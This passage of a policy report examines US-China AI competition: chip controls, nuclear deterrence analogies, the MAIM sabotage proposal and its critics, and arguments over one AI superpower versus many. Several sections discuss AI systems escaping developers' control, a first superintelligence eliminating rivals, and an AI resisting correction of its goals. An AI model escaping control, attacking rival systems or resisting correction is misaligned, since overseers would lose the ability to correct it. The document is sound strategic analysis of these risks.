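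According to the same story, Zhipu's next large model, GLM-5.5, missed its planned release in November. The rule that took effect on the 19th can't explain much of that delay, which one source blamed partly on American companies getting better at blocking distillation. The new rule could push the release further into 2027, but the two measures came so close together that their effects will be hard to separate. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told VOA that blocking distillation mainly slows updates to existing models, whereas losing computing power hurts the large training runs behind new ones.

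However, China narrowed the gap while the older controls were in force. Britain's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in mid-2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The gap measured by Bloomberg Intelligence fell from 15 per cent to 3 per cent during 2026. Its analyst Robert Lea thinks Chinese researchers have learned to get more out of the hardware they have, which could weaken the effect of the controls.

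These figures suggest that the controls haven't produced a lead that China can't close. They don't prove that the controls failed, because China might have caught up completely without them. DeepSeek and Zhipu are working with Huawei to build systems from Chinese chips. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" for finding out whether those systems can sustain long training runs.

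Even if the new controls add several months to the American lead, it isn't clear that anyone would use those months for safety work. Anthropic's condition depends on its lead over any competitor, including OpenAI and Google, which the controls don't hold back. The accord doesn't require the companies to slow down when China falls behind. Washington has a policy to increase the lead, but it hasn't said how large the lead must be before American companies should slow down.

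## Whether nuclear deterrence carries over to AI

If the American lead in AI keeps growing, China will have to decide whether it can accept the result. During the Cold War, nuclear deterrence let two hostile powers tolerate each other's strength. Several strategists have asked whether something similar could work for superintelligence.

### How mutual assured destruction worked

Mutual assured destruction (MAD) exists between two enemies when each has a second-strike capability that could destroy the other's society. Even a very effective first strike is unlikely to destroy a large arsenal completely. If a country has 200 nuclear weapons and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, the attacker should still expect two to survive, and has only a 13 per cent chance of destroying all 200. As with the safeguards on the Goldsboro bombs, though, a single event could disable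 all the weapons, such as an attack that stopped the whole force from receiving orders.

Each side also had to know roughly what weapons the other had, because a secret arsenal could be used to retaliate but couldn't deter an attack. Submarines were ideal because a rival could count them in port but couldn't find them at sea.

If both conditions hold, a first strike gains nothing, so a leader who gets an ambiguous warning can wait for a clearer one. Plans to launch on warning reduced this advantage.

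In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon credits Schelling with explaining that nuclear weapons changed so much because a country can use them on an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and a population about 7 per cent the size of America's, yet its weapons make it quite safe from invasion. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which depends on size, strength and skill. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the weaker side can win if it cares more.

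### Whether AI could undo it

A country could escape nuclear deterrence only with a first strike that disarmed its enemy or a nearly perfect defence. Fearon doubts that AI will provide either. A disarming strike needs thousands of uncertain steps to go right at once, and nobody can rehearse it. The defender can add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or move missile submarines into lakes such as Superior and Baikal. If a general picks a plan by tossing a coin in private, even a superintelligence can't predict the choice. Even a perfect missile shield wouldn't stop bombs delivered by other means.

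Fearon admits that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders. But he thinks we can't usefully discuss policy if we assume AI could have any power consistent with physics.

Fearon's best argument is probably that a country can't rehearse a first strike. An AI could simulate the attack a million times, but a president would still be risking the country's cities on the simulation being right. His argument is weaker on timing, because new submarines take years to build and an intelligence explosion might not allow that long. Fearon accepts that a rush to restore second-strike forces could itself be dangerous.

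Leaders might also not believe him. Karl Mueller, a RAND researcher who wrote another chapter of the collection, argues that stability depends on what leaders expect AI to do, whether or not they are right. Japan started a disastrous war in 1941 because its leaders were desperate about their prospects, and Mueller can imagine Chinese leaders feeling similarly desperate if they were about to lose the AI race decisively. He therefore advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI could do militarily. He concedes that AI companies are heard more than the American government on this subject, and that they exaggerate to attract investors.

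### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) proposed a counterpart to MAD called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, each power deters the other from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage the attempt. Hendrycks and Khoja defend the idea against its critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). Unlike Fearon, they think a state with sole control of superintelligence might be able to overcome nuclear deterrence. They also expect its rivals to distrust any promise not to do so, which is another case of the commitment problem.

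The threat has four steps:

1. **Observe.** Each state watches the other's AI projects, mainly by spying.
2. **Warn.** It tells the rival what it won't tolerate. The main example is "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors without human researchers.
3. **Disrupt.** If the rival carries on, the state interferes in a limited way, for instance with a covert cyberattack that spoils a training run.
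4. **Escalate.** If that fails, the state does more damage. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review by an American think tank, includes strikes on data centres and their energy supply.

According to Hendrycks and Khoja, frontier AI is easy to sabotage at present. Data centres are too large and hot to put underground easily, most companies have lax security, and the supply of advanced chips depends on a few fragile links. A state could exploit these weaknesses without good AI of its own. If deterrence through the threat of such sabotage (Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM) worked, it could therefore stop one power from becoming the only AI superpower even after it had pulled well ahead.

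Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang claimed in their paper that the AI superpowers are already in a state of mutual deterrence. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they wrote more cautiously that the world "may soon" enter it. The cautious version is easier to defend. Rivals can probably damage each other's AI projects today, but the threat of damage is a deterrent only if it changes what someone does. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves report that most frontier companies plan for recursion, in which AI develops better AI, even though the threat is supposed to discourage it.

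It's also uncertain whether the trailing country would want to sabotage the leading one. Mueller suggests that China might let the United States reach AGI first, then steal the technology and put it to better use. Stalin did something similar in the 1940s, when his spies copied the American bomb project instead of sabotaging it.

### Watching a rival's progress

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold thinks MAIM's greatest weakness is its first step, detecting a rival's progress. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) warns that both spies and inspectors who watch chips and data centres could miss a better algorithm. Senior officials from two American administrations said they were surprised when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Frontier research also goes on in many laboratories, and its progress may come in bursts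 too short for spies to notice in time. Spying could itself raise tensions, because a company can't tell whether an intruder wants to measure its progress or steal its model.

A government could therefore miss a real bid for dominance or attack a harmless project. In Arnold's example, China stockpiles chips for a national cloud computing service, and the United States mistakes this for a rush to build superintelligence.

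False alarms about a rival's AI project could outnumber correct ones. Suppose a rival has a 2 per cent chance of starting a secret bid for dominance in any year, and that spies notice 90 per cent of real bids but also raise a false alarm in 10 per cent of the years without one. Over 1,000 such years, they would raise 18 correct alarms and 98 false ones, so about five alarms in six would be false. When American screens falsely showed a Soviet attack in 1979, officers could check the radars within minutes, and the absence of arriving missiles would also have disproved the warning. A false alarm about an AI project might last for months because there is no similar event to disprove it.

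Hendrycks and Khoja reply that hidden and sudden progress would frighten rivals even if no one had thought of MAIM. They also say that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. MAIM includes proposals for transparency and inspections, which should reduce mistakes.

They are right that MAIM didn't create the fear. But a government that has announced a policy of sabotage may feel it has to act on evidence it would otherwise have kept studying. Starting with a small disruption limits the harm from a false alarm, as long as the target doesn't retaliate. The reply also depends on slow progress. If a recursion took only weeks, inspectors would have to catch the preparations, which look much like ordinary AI research.

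### Vague red lines

A red line is an act that a state says it will respond to. *Refining MAIM*, published by MIRI, where Scher works, treats a clearly communicated red line as part of the definition of deterrence, and finds that MAIM in its present form doesn't meet the conditions for stable deterrence. Another critic, David Abecassis, worries that a recursion could be over within days or weeks, so a rival that waited for the red line to be crossed would respond too late.

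Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a huge fleet of AI systems building the next generation by itself would be a clear enough case. They agree that a threat to act once somebody reaches "AGI" would be too vague, but deny that red lines have to be precise. American generals have suggested that a devastating cyberattack on vital infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how devastating, and no rival has tested the threat by taking down the power grid. States could also clarify their limits by talking to each other or by responding mildly to early violations.

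Mueller partly supports them. A state that knows exactly where the line is can safely go right up to it, while a vaguer threat might keep it further away. Leaders also dislike rigid commitments, and both American and Russian leaders have recently failed to carry out threats of this kind.

The comparison with the power grid is flawed because everybody would notice a blackout, but outsiders might not know whether a recursion had begun. That doubt would add to the doubt about how a rival would respond, which exists in both cases. A company might automate half of its research one year, three quarters the next and nearly all of it the year after. A rival would have to choose a threshold along the way, and the company might not realise when it had crossed that threshold.

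### What sabotage can achieve

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND argued in a March 2025 commentary that a threat of sabotage gives a state little reason to give up its superintelligence project. The state loses the project if it gives in, and it also loses the project if it ignores the threat and is sabotaged, so it might as well try.

Suppose dominance is worth 100 to a state and having no project is worth 0. Even if sabotage would succeed nine times in ten, racing is worth 10 on average, so the threat doesn't deter the state. Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) only takes away a gain the state hoped for, whereas under mutual assured destruction (MAD), a country that starts a nuclear war loses cities it would have kept by doing nothing.

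Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the state would have to spend heavily to protect its project if it defied the threat. If protection reduced the payoff from racing by 15, to −5, the state would do better to stop. But a state that valued dominance at 200 would still race. They argue that the threat would be useful even then, because it could push the state towards methods less dangerous than a recursion. A state that kept going through several rounds of disruption would also have revealed its intentions, and others could then consider what Hendrycks and Khoja call "sober next steps".

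The threat of sabotage could affect safety as well as peace. If it made developers keep people in charge of AI research, it would reduce the risk of losing control of AI. But a developer that feared sabotage might also hide its work from outside testers, or pay for protection out of its safety budget.

The other danger is that sabotage leads to war. Rehman and his colleagues worry about premature attacks based on poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja again blame the race itself, and say that escalating by agreed steps would be less chaotic than sudden attacks. They even think that a country with weak AI, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing a rival's best models.

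Mueller's chapter points to a difficulty that graduated steps don't remove. Nobody could bomb American data centres anonymously, and an attack large enough to cripple the industry would risk a severe response from a nuclear power. Smaller attacks are easier to hide but probably do less damage. The sabotage a state dares to carry out may therefore be too weak to stop a rival's AI project, in which case nuclear deterrence would be protecting the state that was racing.

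### Preventing instead of retaliating

Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* examines the parallel that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang draw between mutual assured destruction (MAD) and mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). He and Oscar Delaney argue that MAIM would lack the reliable retaliation of nuclear deterrence, and that victims might not know who had attacked them. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two systems differ, but don't see this as a fault. They argue that a state practising MAIM acts when it sees a threatening project, rather than waiting to be attacked, so the developer has reason to fear sabotage even if it couldn't identify the saboteur. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and hope it will hold for some years, until states can move to something more stable.

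This answers Wildeford's point, but MAIM loses much of its support from nuclear history. The long peace between the superpowers is then weak evidence about MAIM, and the better precedents are attacks on countries trying to get the bomb. Unlike the United States and China, those countries didn't yet have nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

MAIM's reliance on prevention also makes waiting riskier. A state can wait under MAD because it will still be able to retaliate later, but a state that waits under MAIM may lose its last chance to stop its rival. Arnold describes a spiral of mutual fear like the one Schelling studied. MAIM depends on effective sabotage, but the more effective sabotage is, the more each side has to fear from acting second.

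Rehman and his colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the phrase better describes a bid for total dominance, and that stopping such a bid is self-defence. Whether sabotage is coercion or self-defence depends on what the targeted project is for, and a frightened rival may not know. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a threat of sabotage would make agreements easier to enforce, since each side would have a way to stop a rival that broke its promises.

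### Making an attack pointless

Mueller's chapter describes how a country can discourage attacks on its AI. It can protect its projects so that attacks fail, threaten to punish the attacker, or reassure the rival and reward it for not attacking. He warns that these methods can conflict. For example, a country can't fully protect its data centres and also leave them exposed to show that it means no harm.

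MAIM's designers prefer that AI projects stay exposed to attack. They advise states not to fortify them heavily and, as Arnold notes, to build data centres in rural areas where an attack would cause no civilian casualties. Mueller points out that a country trying to deter an attack might instead build near civilians, because that makes its threat to retaliate easier to believe.

Two later proposals put more weight on resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) draw on the developments that stabilised the Cold War rivalry to argue that the United States should make its AI industry better able to withstand an attack. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint and assurance, as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

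Resilience has an advantage over MAIM because it gives a rival less reason to strike. But unlike a submarine that survives an attack, which can only retaliate, a well-protected AI project might go on to disarm the enemy. Protecting it could therefore frighten a rival more than protecting submarines did, unless the rival also had reason to trust how the project's owner would use it. That is presumably why Mazarr includes restraint and assurance.

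### Faster or slower

In their chapters, Kreps and Brundage disagree about the speed of the race. Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the "pre-AGI zone", when everybody expects powerful AI but nobody knows how close a rival is. She compares it with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the superpowers' uncertainty about each other contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Getting through this period quickly would leave less time for such crises. AGI might then help to prevent them, for example by predicting how a rival would interpret a blockade.

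Her argument works only if governments know roughly how far their rivals have got, and she admits that a state which disclosed its progress could lose ground to one that didn't. The Cold War example also supports her less than it seems to, because it is better evidence for openness than for speed. The United States made its worst mistakes in estimating Soviet missiles while both arsenals were growing fast, and it corrected its estimates with better intelligence.

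Brundage, who thinks that speed is itself the danger, describes four kinds of crisis that it makes more likely:

- a "flash war", in which automated systems react to each other faster than people can stop them, as trading programs did in the stock market crash of May 2010;
- an attack by a state that fears its rival's next system;
- a terrorist attack using AI;
- a loss of control.

He notes that the superpowers had years to develop the ideas, diplomacy and confidence-building measures that made MAD fairly stable. With AI, the balance could change within weeks or months. He proposes common safety and security standards, with ways to verify compliance and rewards for it. He thinks agreement is possible because neither the United States nor China would benefit if the other lost control of its AI.

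The disagreement is about whether speed raises the yearly danger by more than it shortens the period. Nobody knows the yearly chance of a catastrophic crisis or how much hurrying would raise it. If the chance were 2 per cent a year, the total would be 33 per cent over 20 years but only 10 per cent over five, so Kreps would be right to hurry. If hurrying raised the yearly chance to 8 per cent, the five-year total would be 34 per cent, and nothing would be gained.

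Kreps and Brundage also start from very different forecasts. Kreps expects full AGI to take 15 to 30 years, while Brundage expected AI to do nearly all economically valuable computer work better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. AGI might still arrive later than Brundage fears even if Kreps persuaded everyone to go faster than she expects.

### Bombs and AI compared

Like nuclear weapons, AI needs large, expensive facilities and can harm both sides, but most of its other features make deterrence harder. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, notes that weapons reached rivals quickly even before the digital era, and predicts that AI will spread faster because it is easier to copy. The Soviet Union still had to make its own plutonium after stealing the American design, whereas a country with enough chips could run a stolen model almost at once. Theft would weaken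 a monopoly, but it would also give more actors access to dangerous systems.

The biggest difference between nuclear weapons and AI is that developers could lose control of an AI system. Deterrence works on leaders who fear punishment, but governments might have no threat that would deter a system that had escaped its developers. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that even a country's allies would have reason to worry about a recursion, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems, because the allies would suffer too if it went wrong.

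| | Nuclear weapons | AI | Effect on deterrence between two powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical needs (alike) | Bomb material from large plants | Advanced chips in large data centres | Rivals can watch both, and can threaten both |
| Shared danger (alike) | A war could ruin both sides | A loss of control could ruin both sides | Both sides have a reason for restraint |
| Visible tests | Explosions leave traces abroad | Tests can stay inside a laboratory | Rivals are less sure of each other's strength |
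| Civilian use | Reactors have one, warheads don't | The same model can serve shops and armies | Harmless projects can look threatening |
| Private owners | Governments control the weapons | Companies build and run most leading systems | A government may be unable to promise restraint |
| Copying and theft | A thief still needs bomb material | A thief needs only enough chips | A lead is harder to keep |
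| Pace | Major advances took years | Major advances can take months | Leaders have less time to learn or negotiate |
| Escape from control | A bomb can explode by accident but has no goals | A system may resist correction | Threats against its owner may not stop it |

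## The case for and against a single AI superpower

Deterrence between two AI powers would depend on guesses about each other's progress, which is one reason to hope that one of them wins. No country has ever been the only AI superpower, so the case for one rests on argument, and the nearest thing to evidence is how the United States behaved in the late 1940s and after 1991. A world with one AI power might be safer to live in even if it would be unwise to try to reach it from a world with two, but people often treat these as one question.

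### What a lead could buy

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a well-known argument that an American lead in AI would help make it safe. He expected superintelligence to give its owner complete dominance over countries without it, so he wanted the United States to build it first. Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". He argued that the United States could use part of its lead to make its systems safe during the intelligence explosion, and then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength.

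Suppose the United States is twelve months ahead. It could stop for six months of safety work and still be six months ahead. But it can use those months only once, and it has to know how many it has. If its intelligence agencies estimate the lead at between two and twelve months, a government determined to stay ahead can pause for less than two. Even two months might be optimistic, because the CIA's last estimate of the date of the first Soviet bomb was wrong by almost four years.

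In September 2026, Dario Amodei similarly called for the largest possible lead so that democracies would have time to slow down. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) points out that he had earlier called on democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority". Chinese officials can't tell whether the United States would use a larger lead to slow down or to gain military superiority, because chip controls would help with both.

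Both arguments support a bigger lead, which a country can have without being the only superpower. A country that is a year ahead still has a rival, and has to cut its safety work short when that rival gets close. It would be free of this deadline only if no rival could catch up.

A government with a lead that large could halt the development of more powerful AI for decades and stop everyone else from continuing it. It would also lose its main justification for rushing. Two hostile powers, by contrast, might keep building better AI and aiming weapons at each other indefinitely. Even if the chance of a catastrophic war were only 0.5 per cent a year, the chance of at least one over two centuries would be 63 per cent.

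But rivalries don't always last for centuries. France and Germany fought three major wars between 1870 and 1945, but a war between them is now almost unthinkable. A single superpower might also not last long enough to enforce a pause of several decades.

A superpower enforcing a ban would also have to monitor many projects. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research projects in 37 countries. The superpower would probably need AI to monitor them, though not necessarily superintelligence. An AI would need less wisdom to enforce a ban than to design its own successors. But a government that could inspect every computer in the world could use the same system to find its critics.

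### Why a government might not spend its lead on safety

Aschenbrenner's plan works only if the leading government cares enough about safety to give up some of its lead. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration does. It has announced that it wants "global AI dominance", but they think it has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people intend. In early 2025 it set out to dismiss all probationary federal employees, including, they say, most of those working on AI. The next administration might be more careful, but a lead built up under a careful president could also pass to a careless successor.

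The effort to gain a lead may also make a country less willing to use it to slow down. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a tentative research note, warns that if the United States pooled its AI companies to beat China, it might find it politically harder to slow down at the crucial moment, even with a bigger lead. Voters who had heard for years that everything depended on winning wouldn't easily accept a halt when the country was close to winning.

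A superpower that nobody could catch would have less to fear from halting development, which is why most of the race models favour a sole developer. It could still hurry for other reasons, such as money, new medicines or an approaching election.

### Who would control the winner

An AI that could defeat China's armed forces could presumably also defeat any police force or army unit that tried to stop its owners at home. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the company, project leader or security agency controlling it would have a decisive advantage over the rest of the United States, and that a coup would be far more likely to succeed. They agree that a world dominated by a democratic United States would be better than one dominated by China or Russia, but they worry that the United States might not stay democratic after it won.

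Nuclear weapons never created this danger to the same degree, because a president can't use them to arrest a senator or find a journalist's source. A coup normally needs many people, any of whom might refuse, but AI could do their work. Katzke and Futerman therefore think a superintelligence would have to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, as a soldier should refuse an illegal order. Working out those principles takes public debate and engineering, and a secret race leaves little time for either.

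Two rival powers could each fall to a small group in the same way. But a dictator who captured one of them would still face a strong foreign rival, and his opponents would have somewhere to flee. A dictator who captured a single AI superpower would face far fewer threats to his rule.

The danger also depends on how many AI projects the country has. Forethought compares a single Western AGI project with several:

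| | Likely effect of merging Western AGI work into one project | What could change this |
|---|---|---|
| Racing between Western companies | Less | Regulation could also slow several companies |
| Racing with China | Unclear | Pooled chips could widen the lead, but China might pool its own or blockade Taiwan |
| Theft of AI models | Unclear | The project might have better security, but thieves would try harder and sooner |
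| Concentration of power | More | Outside companies could sell access to its models, and laws could limit what it does |

Forethought's best guess, which it calls very uncertain, is that merging AI projects into one would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. A lone project would have no competitor with the skill and motive to expose it if, for example, somebody secretly trained its AI to obey one person. It would have little reason to sell its best systems to the public. It would also become closer to the government, because a president can pay more attention to one project than to ten. Rules could reduce these problems, but a powerful enough project might ignore them.

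The guess depends partly on Forethought's belief that governments can regulate a race between several companies. Such regulation looks harder than it did in 2024, because the main American attempt by late 2026 was a voluntary accord that didn't limit the companies' speed. Even with a lead over China, a single AI superpower would have to choose between the risks of several competing companies and those of one very powerful project.

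### One superintelligence or many

*The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, asks whether people would be safer with one superintelligence or many. The question concerns the number of AI systems that act for themselves, not the number of states. A single AI superpower could build hundreds of superintelligences, while two powers could end up with only one between them if the first system disabled the second.

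Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that each system has a 10 per cent chance of sharing human values. If there is only one system, humanity has a 10 per cent chance of a good outcome. If there are many, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side, and people might survive by joining coalitions, as small states do. They tentatively conclude that many systems would be safer than one, unless the systems fought so often that people died as bystanders.

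Their argument depends on how much damage one hostile system can do:

| Number of systems | Chance that at least one shares human values | Chance that all do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 1% |
| 10 | 65% | Almost zero |

Having more systems is safer if one friendly system can protect everyone, but more dangerous if one hostile system can kill everyone, perhaps with an engineered disease. The table also assumes that the systems' values are independent, but systems trained in similar ways would probably share faults. Two rival countries might produce more varied systems than two companies in the same city, although training Chinese models on the answers of American ones would reduce that variety.

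Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also ask when the first superintelligence would end up alone. In their simplest model it attacks as soon as it can, and it eliminates the second system if

attack time < lag + defence time,

where the lag is how far behind the second system is. Suppose an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defence takes 3. If the second system is 15 days behind, its defence is ready on day 18 and both survive. If it is 60 days behind, the attack comes a month before it could even start on a defence.

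China has been about seven months behind the United States, which would be a dangerous lag in this model. But China already has an army, nuclear weapons and computer security, so it wouldn't be starting its defence from nothing. The model therefore probably exaggerates how easily a leading state could eliminate its rival.

In a later version, a system that doesn't know whether it is ahead has more reason to defend itself than to attack, because its attack might come too late. Secrecy about who is ahead could therefore help keep the peace, although most proposals for AI agreements call for more openness. The conclusions differ because this version assumes that the systems can't make deals with each other, whereas governments can, and openness makes their deals easier to check.

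### Why racing may defeat itself

Even if life under a single AI superpower would be safe, the attempt to create one could be disastrous. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Katzke and Futerman reply that the assumptions behind such a race are also the best reasons to avoid it. Their argument has seven steps:

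1. Superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive strategic advantage, even over nuclear powers.
2. States are rational, understand this, and care most about their own survival.
3. Each state therefore has a reason to get there first.
4. But each also has a reason to attack a rival that is about to succeed, or to steal its work.
5. An AI that could defeat every army would be catastrophic if its developers lost control of it, and a race makes that more likely.
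6. If they kept control, the few people in charge could seize power at home.
7. Both states would therefore be safer if neither raced.

They see only three ways for a leader to avoid the fourth step. The rival might not realise what is at stake, but then it isn't racing, and the leader has no need to hurry. The leader might hide its project, which is unlikely to work with something that needs enormous data centres. Or the rival might expect to win, but then the race is too close for either side to spend time on safety. This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's argument, because a lead long enough to leave time for safety would also frighten China.

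However, a rival can be partly aware of the danger. Chinese leaders might want better AI for the economy, and get close to superintelligence, without believing in it firmly enough to risk a war. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence of it. The United States could then have a reason to hurry while facing little risk of attack, at least until the last stage.

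Theft creates a similar dilemma for the leader. Poor security lets the rival copy its work and erase the lead, but excellent security leaves the rival with no way to keep up and more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman suggest that a rival might risk a limited attack with cyber weapons or conventional missiles, hoping the United States wouldn't respond with nuclear weapons. Such an attack would face the same difficulties as sabotage under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

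Fearon rejects the first step. If nuclear deterrence would survive superintelligence, there is much less reason to race or to attack anyone who does. That doesn't refute Katzke and Futerman, who claim only that the danger follows from the racers' own assumptions. But it means their argument doesn't apply to people who want the United States to stay ahead for the sake of trade and ordinary military strength. Katzke and Futerman say this was still the dominant view in American politics in 2024.

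On the fifth step, they take no position on how likely a loss of control is overall. They argue that only a very sudden jump in capability could give one state a decisive advantage, because gradual progress would give rivals time to catch up or intervene. After such a jump, safety methods that worked on the previous generation might fail, and developers would have little time to find new ones. The argument is convincing unless AI can speed up safety research as much as it speeds up everything else, and nobody knows yet whether it can.

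Rendall and colleagues name three risks of a race: being overtaken by a rival, war, and humanity losing control of AI. Several of the ways they say a race could lead to war don't require superintelligence to give anyone a decisive advantage, so those risks would remain even if Fearon were right. A weaker nuclear power that was losing ground might let computers decide when to launch. One side could secretly disable the other's weapons by hacking, so that both went to war expecting to win. A race would also make disputes over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, even more dangerous.

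Rendall and colleagues also suggest that a country which discovers how to make AI safer could share the method without waiting for an agreement, for the same selfish reason that the United States publicised its coded locks.

### What a state gains by racing alone

Many people describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman call it a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The paper's table seems to print this last pair the other way round, but only this order fits the argument.)

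With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11 per cent chance that its rival will too. That is why Katzke and Futerman think verification needn't be very reliable. But the result depends heavily on how much a state would gain by racing alone:

| Value of racing alone | Chance of the rival's restraint needed to make holding back worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 2 | More than 11% |
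| 9 | More than 50% |
| 12 | No chance is high enough |

If winning alone is worth 12, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again. The result therefore depends heavily on the assumption that states care mainly about survival. A government that cares only about survival has little to gain from winning alone if the attempt could bring war or a loss of control. But a government that wants to dominate the world might value winning alone at 12 or more.

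Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a state that cares only about survival would build superintelligence anyway. The United States is about to build it and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If the United States holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it, which American leaders consider just as bad. Building is therefore less risky. An agreement would change the decision if it cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10 per cent. A large enough risk of war would also change it. If building carried an additional 15 per cent chance of an equally disastrous war, the combined risk would be 23.5 per cent, and holding back would be safer.

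### How a leader could make a promise believable

A country leading in AI could remove much of its rival's reason to attack by promising not to threaten the rival's survival, if the rival believed the promise. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) look for ways the United States could make such a promise convincing. They identify two special difficulties. A penalty for breaking the promise that would hurt the United States today might seem trivial once AI had made the country far richer and stronger. The country's intentions could also change, because new leaders took over or because the power corrupted the existing ones.

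In Patell and Guest's formal model, for a government to keep a promise not to dominate its rival, the penalty for breaking the promise has to be at least as large as the gain from domination. Suppose domination is worth 100 to an aggressive government. If it spends 20 on a gesture of goodwill, it can still dominate the rival later and finish 80 ahead, so the gesture doesn't prove that it will keep its promise. It also finishes 80 ahead if breaking the promise does 20 worth of damage to its reputation. But if it hands over a deposit of 120, which it gets back only by keeping its promise, breaking the promise would leave it 20 behind.

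They discuss several ways to apply this idea or to make domination harder:

| Proposal | How it would work | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Public promises | Breaking them would damage the country's reputation | A dominant country might not care, and its voters might approve |
| Rules for AI models | Models would refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty | Users can often get round refusals, and foreigners can't easily check the models |
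| Chips kept abroad | The United States would use them remotely, and the host could destroy them after an American attack | The loss might be small compared with the gain, or the United States might seize the chips |
| Defence-only weapons | They would fire only after an enemy attacked | Either side might fool the sensors, and other weapons would have no such limit |
| Automatic penalties | An American first strike would cut the power to key military data centres | A rival could fake the evidence of a strike |

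The last three would need major technical work, and Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept them today. Coded locks on nuclear weapons are a partial precedent because they show that a state will restrict its own arsenal, although they block unauthorised users and not the government itself. Another partial precedent is the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which allowed United Nations sanctions to return automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

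Patell and Guest also suggest giving Congress more control over decisions to attack. American law generally requires a president to end "hostilities" within 60 days unless Congress approves them, but in 2011 the government argued that its air strikes on Libya didn't count. A bill proposed in 2014 defined a significant armed conflict partly as a combat operation involving members of the armed forces and lasting more than a week. An attack by AI systems might not meet those criteria, because it could involve no soldiers and be over in an hour.

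Even with limits on today's AI, the United States could also use that AI to design new weapons or a successor without those limits. Each AI could refuse to help build a successor without the same limits. But an AI that resisted changes to its goals would be harder to correct if those goals turned out to be wrong, so a promise meant to prevent war could make a loss of control more likely.

Patell and Guest admit that the United States would struggle to reassure a rival that was certain it was about to be dominated, but a rival is unlikely to be certain. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 50 per cent chance that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, a 50 per cent chance that the United States will get one if so, and a 50 per cent chance that it would then destroy their state. The combined risk is 12.5 per cent. If American restraint lowered the last of those chances to 20 per cent, the combined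 risk would fall to 5 per cent. If China would attack only when the risk was above 10 per cent, that reduction would prevent an attack.

Some of these measures could alarm China instead. If the United States announced special rules for weapons designed by AI, for instance, China might conclude that such weapons were nearly ready. Delaying the measures is also risky, because the United States has the most reason to accept limits while China can still hurt it. Once the United States no longer feared an attack, it would have little reason to install a switch that could turn off its data centres.
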